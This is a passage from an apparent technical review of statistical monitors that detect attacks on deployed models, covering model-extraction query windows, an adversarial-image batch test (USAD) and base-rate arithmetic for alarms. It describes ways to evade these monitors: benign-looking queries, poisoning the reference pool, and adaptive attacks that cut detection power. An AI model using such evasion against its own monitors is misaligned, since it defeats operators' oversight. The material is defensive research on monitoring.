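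The benign data was also simpler than live traffic. Each combination drew its benign queries from one source, such as film reviews or medical questions from real chat logs, and split them at random into reference and test pools, so the pools were alike by design. Traffic that changes from week to week would probably cause more alarms.

In a check on five of the combinations, with attackers sending 5% of the queries, increasing the window size from 100 to 1,500 queries raised detection from 1.2% to 74.4%. Attackers could make detection harder by choosing queries that resemble benign ones. In one such experiment, with attackers again sending 5% of the queries, detection fell from 84% to 70%, but the copied model's accuracy also fell, from 76% to 67%.

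Attacks hidden in the reference data did more damage. When attack queries made up 1% of the reference pool, the detection rate for windows with 5% attacks fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. When they made up 5% of the pool, the detector flagged 62.7% of clean windows but only 0.3% of windows with 5% attacks, because the clean windows now differed from the reference data and the attacked ones matched it.

### A batch test on image activations

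*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a batch test for adversarial images, which an attacker has changed slightly to fool a classifier. The test uses internal activations from the classifier's second-to-last layer. Several of the researchers also worked on DUAL, the test that learns diverse kernels.

The method combines two statistics that compare the samples. The first compares how widely the features spread, and the second compares how each image's features vary when random noise is added to the image 200 times. The kernels are fixed, and only the weights that combine the two statistics come from clean data. Shuffling the labels then sets the threshold.

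The proof of the false-alarm guarantee requires estimating those weights on data separate from both samples. Otherwise the reference sample would be treated differently from the other sample, as it is when an operator fits a feature map to it alone. In one experiment, the test flagged 3.8% of clean batches of 50 images at a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%.

With ten adversarial images, Zhou and colleagues' test had almost 100% power against a standard attack, compared with 75% for DUAL, 52% for MMD-FUSE and 34% for MMDAgg. However, they limited the other three methods to combining two kernels each, to match the two statistics in their own test. MMD-FUSE normally combines about ten bandwidths, so it might have done better with its usual settings. Against attackers who tried to evade Zhou and colleagues' test, its power was 82% with ten images and almost 100% with 20. A different adaptive attack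 reduced its power to 45% even with 50 images.

Rare attacks remained difficult to detect. The table shows how often the test raised an alarm at the 5% level, with a reference sample of 100 images.

| Share of adversarial images | Batch of 50 | Batch of 200 | Batch of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 89% | 96% |
| 5% | 15% | 32% | 40% |
| 2% | 5% | 9% | 11% |

Larger batches eventually stop helping because the small reference sample has its own random error. An operator with plenty of benign data could use a larger reference sample.

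Zhou and colleagues also tested a harmless change, from CIFAR-10 images to CIFAR-10.1 images. The two statistics, used separately, flagged 7.8% and 9.8% of the new batches. Adversarial batches scored much higher, so a threshold that flagged only 1% of the harmless new batches still detected more than 99% of the attacks. Harmless changes may be harder to distinguish from real failures in language model traffic, since the Swahili conversations triggered the Mahalanobis detector far more often than most real failures did.

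### How many alarms are true?

A low false-alarm rate doesn't mean that most alarms are true. Suppose that 1 batch in 1,000 contains an attack, and a monitor detects 90% of attacks with a 1% false-alarm rate. Out of 100,000 batches, 100 are bad and the monitor detects 90 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 benign batches, or 999. The share of true alarms is

90 / (90 + 999) ≈ 8%.

About eleven out of every twelve alarms are false. Lowering the false-alarm rate would help much more than improving detection. Even if the monitor caught every attack, only 9% of alarms would be true at the same false-alarm rate. The model-extraction detector has a 0.3% false-alarm rate and detects 59.0% of windows in which 5% of queries are attacks. If 1 window in 1,000 contained attacks at that level, about 16% of its alarms would be true.

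An operator who wants half of all alarms to be true at 90% detection would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.09%. Certifying that rate with 95% confidence takes at least 3,300 independent benign batches, or about five million queries if each batch is a window of 1,500.

A second check is usually more practical. If a language model reviews the flagged batches, dismisses 95% of the false alarms and confirms 90% of the true ones, 81 true alarms and about 50 false ones remain. About 62% of the remaining alarms are true, but overall detection falls from 90% to 81%.

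### Combinations that remain untested

The four experiments differ in what they learn, which vectors they use and what they judge.

| Experiment | Learned part | Vectors | Unit of decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao | Probes trained on labelled examples | Activations of language models | A prompt, request or task |
| Feng and colleagues | Guard model and a Gaussian | Activations of the guard model | A conversation |
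| *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* | None beyond the bandwidth | Text embeddings | A window of queries |
| Zhou and colleagues | Weights for two statistics | Activations of image classifiers | A batch of images |

None of these experiments used a kernel trained on language model activations to test batches of deployed traffic. The adaptive test proposed at ICML 2026 comes closest, but its abstract reports results on a jailbreak dataset and gives no false-alarm rate. The betting tests that retrain a network as data arrive have also not been tried on activations from a language model in live use.

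An operator could fill part of this gap without any attacks by training a deep kernel on older activations, freezing it, comparing one ordinary week of traffic with another, and counting the alarms. Repeating the comparison over many weeks would show how often harmless changes set off the test, which none of these experiments measured on live traffic.
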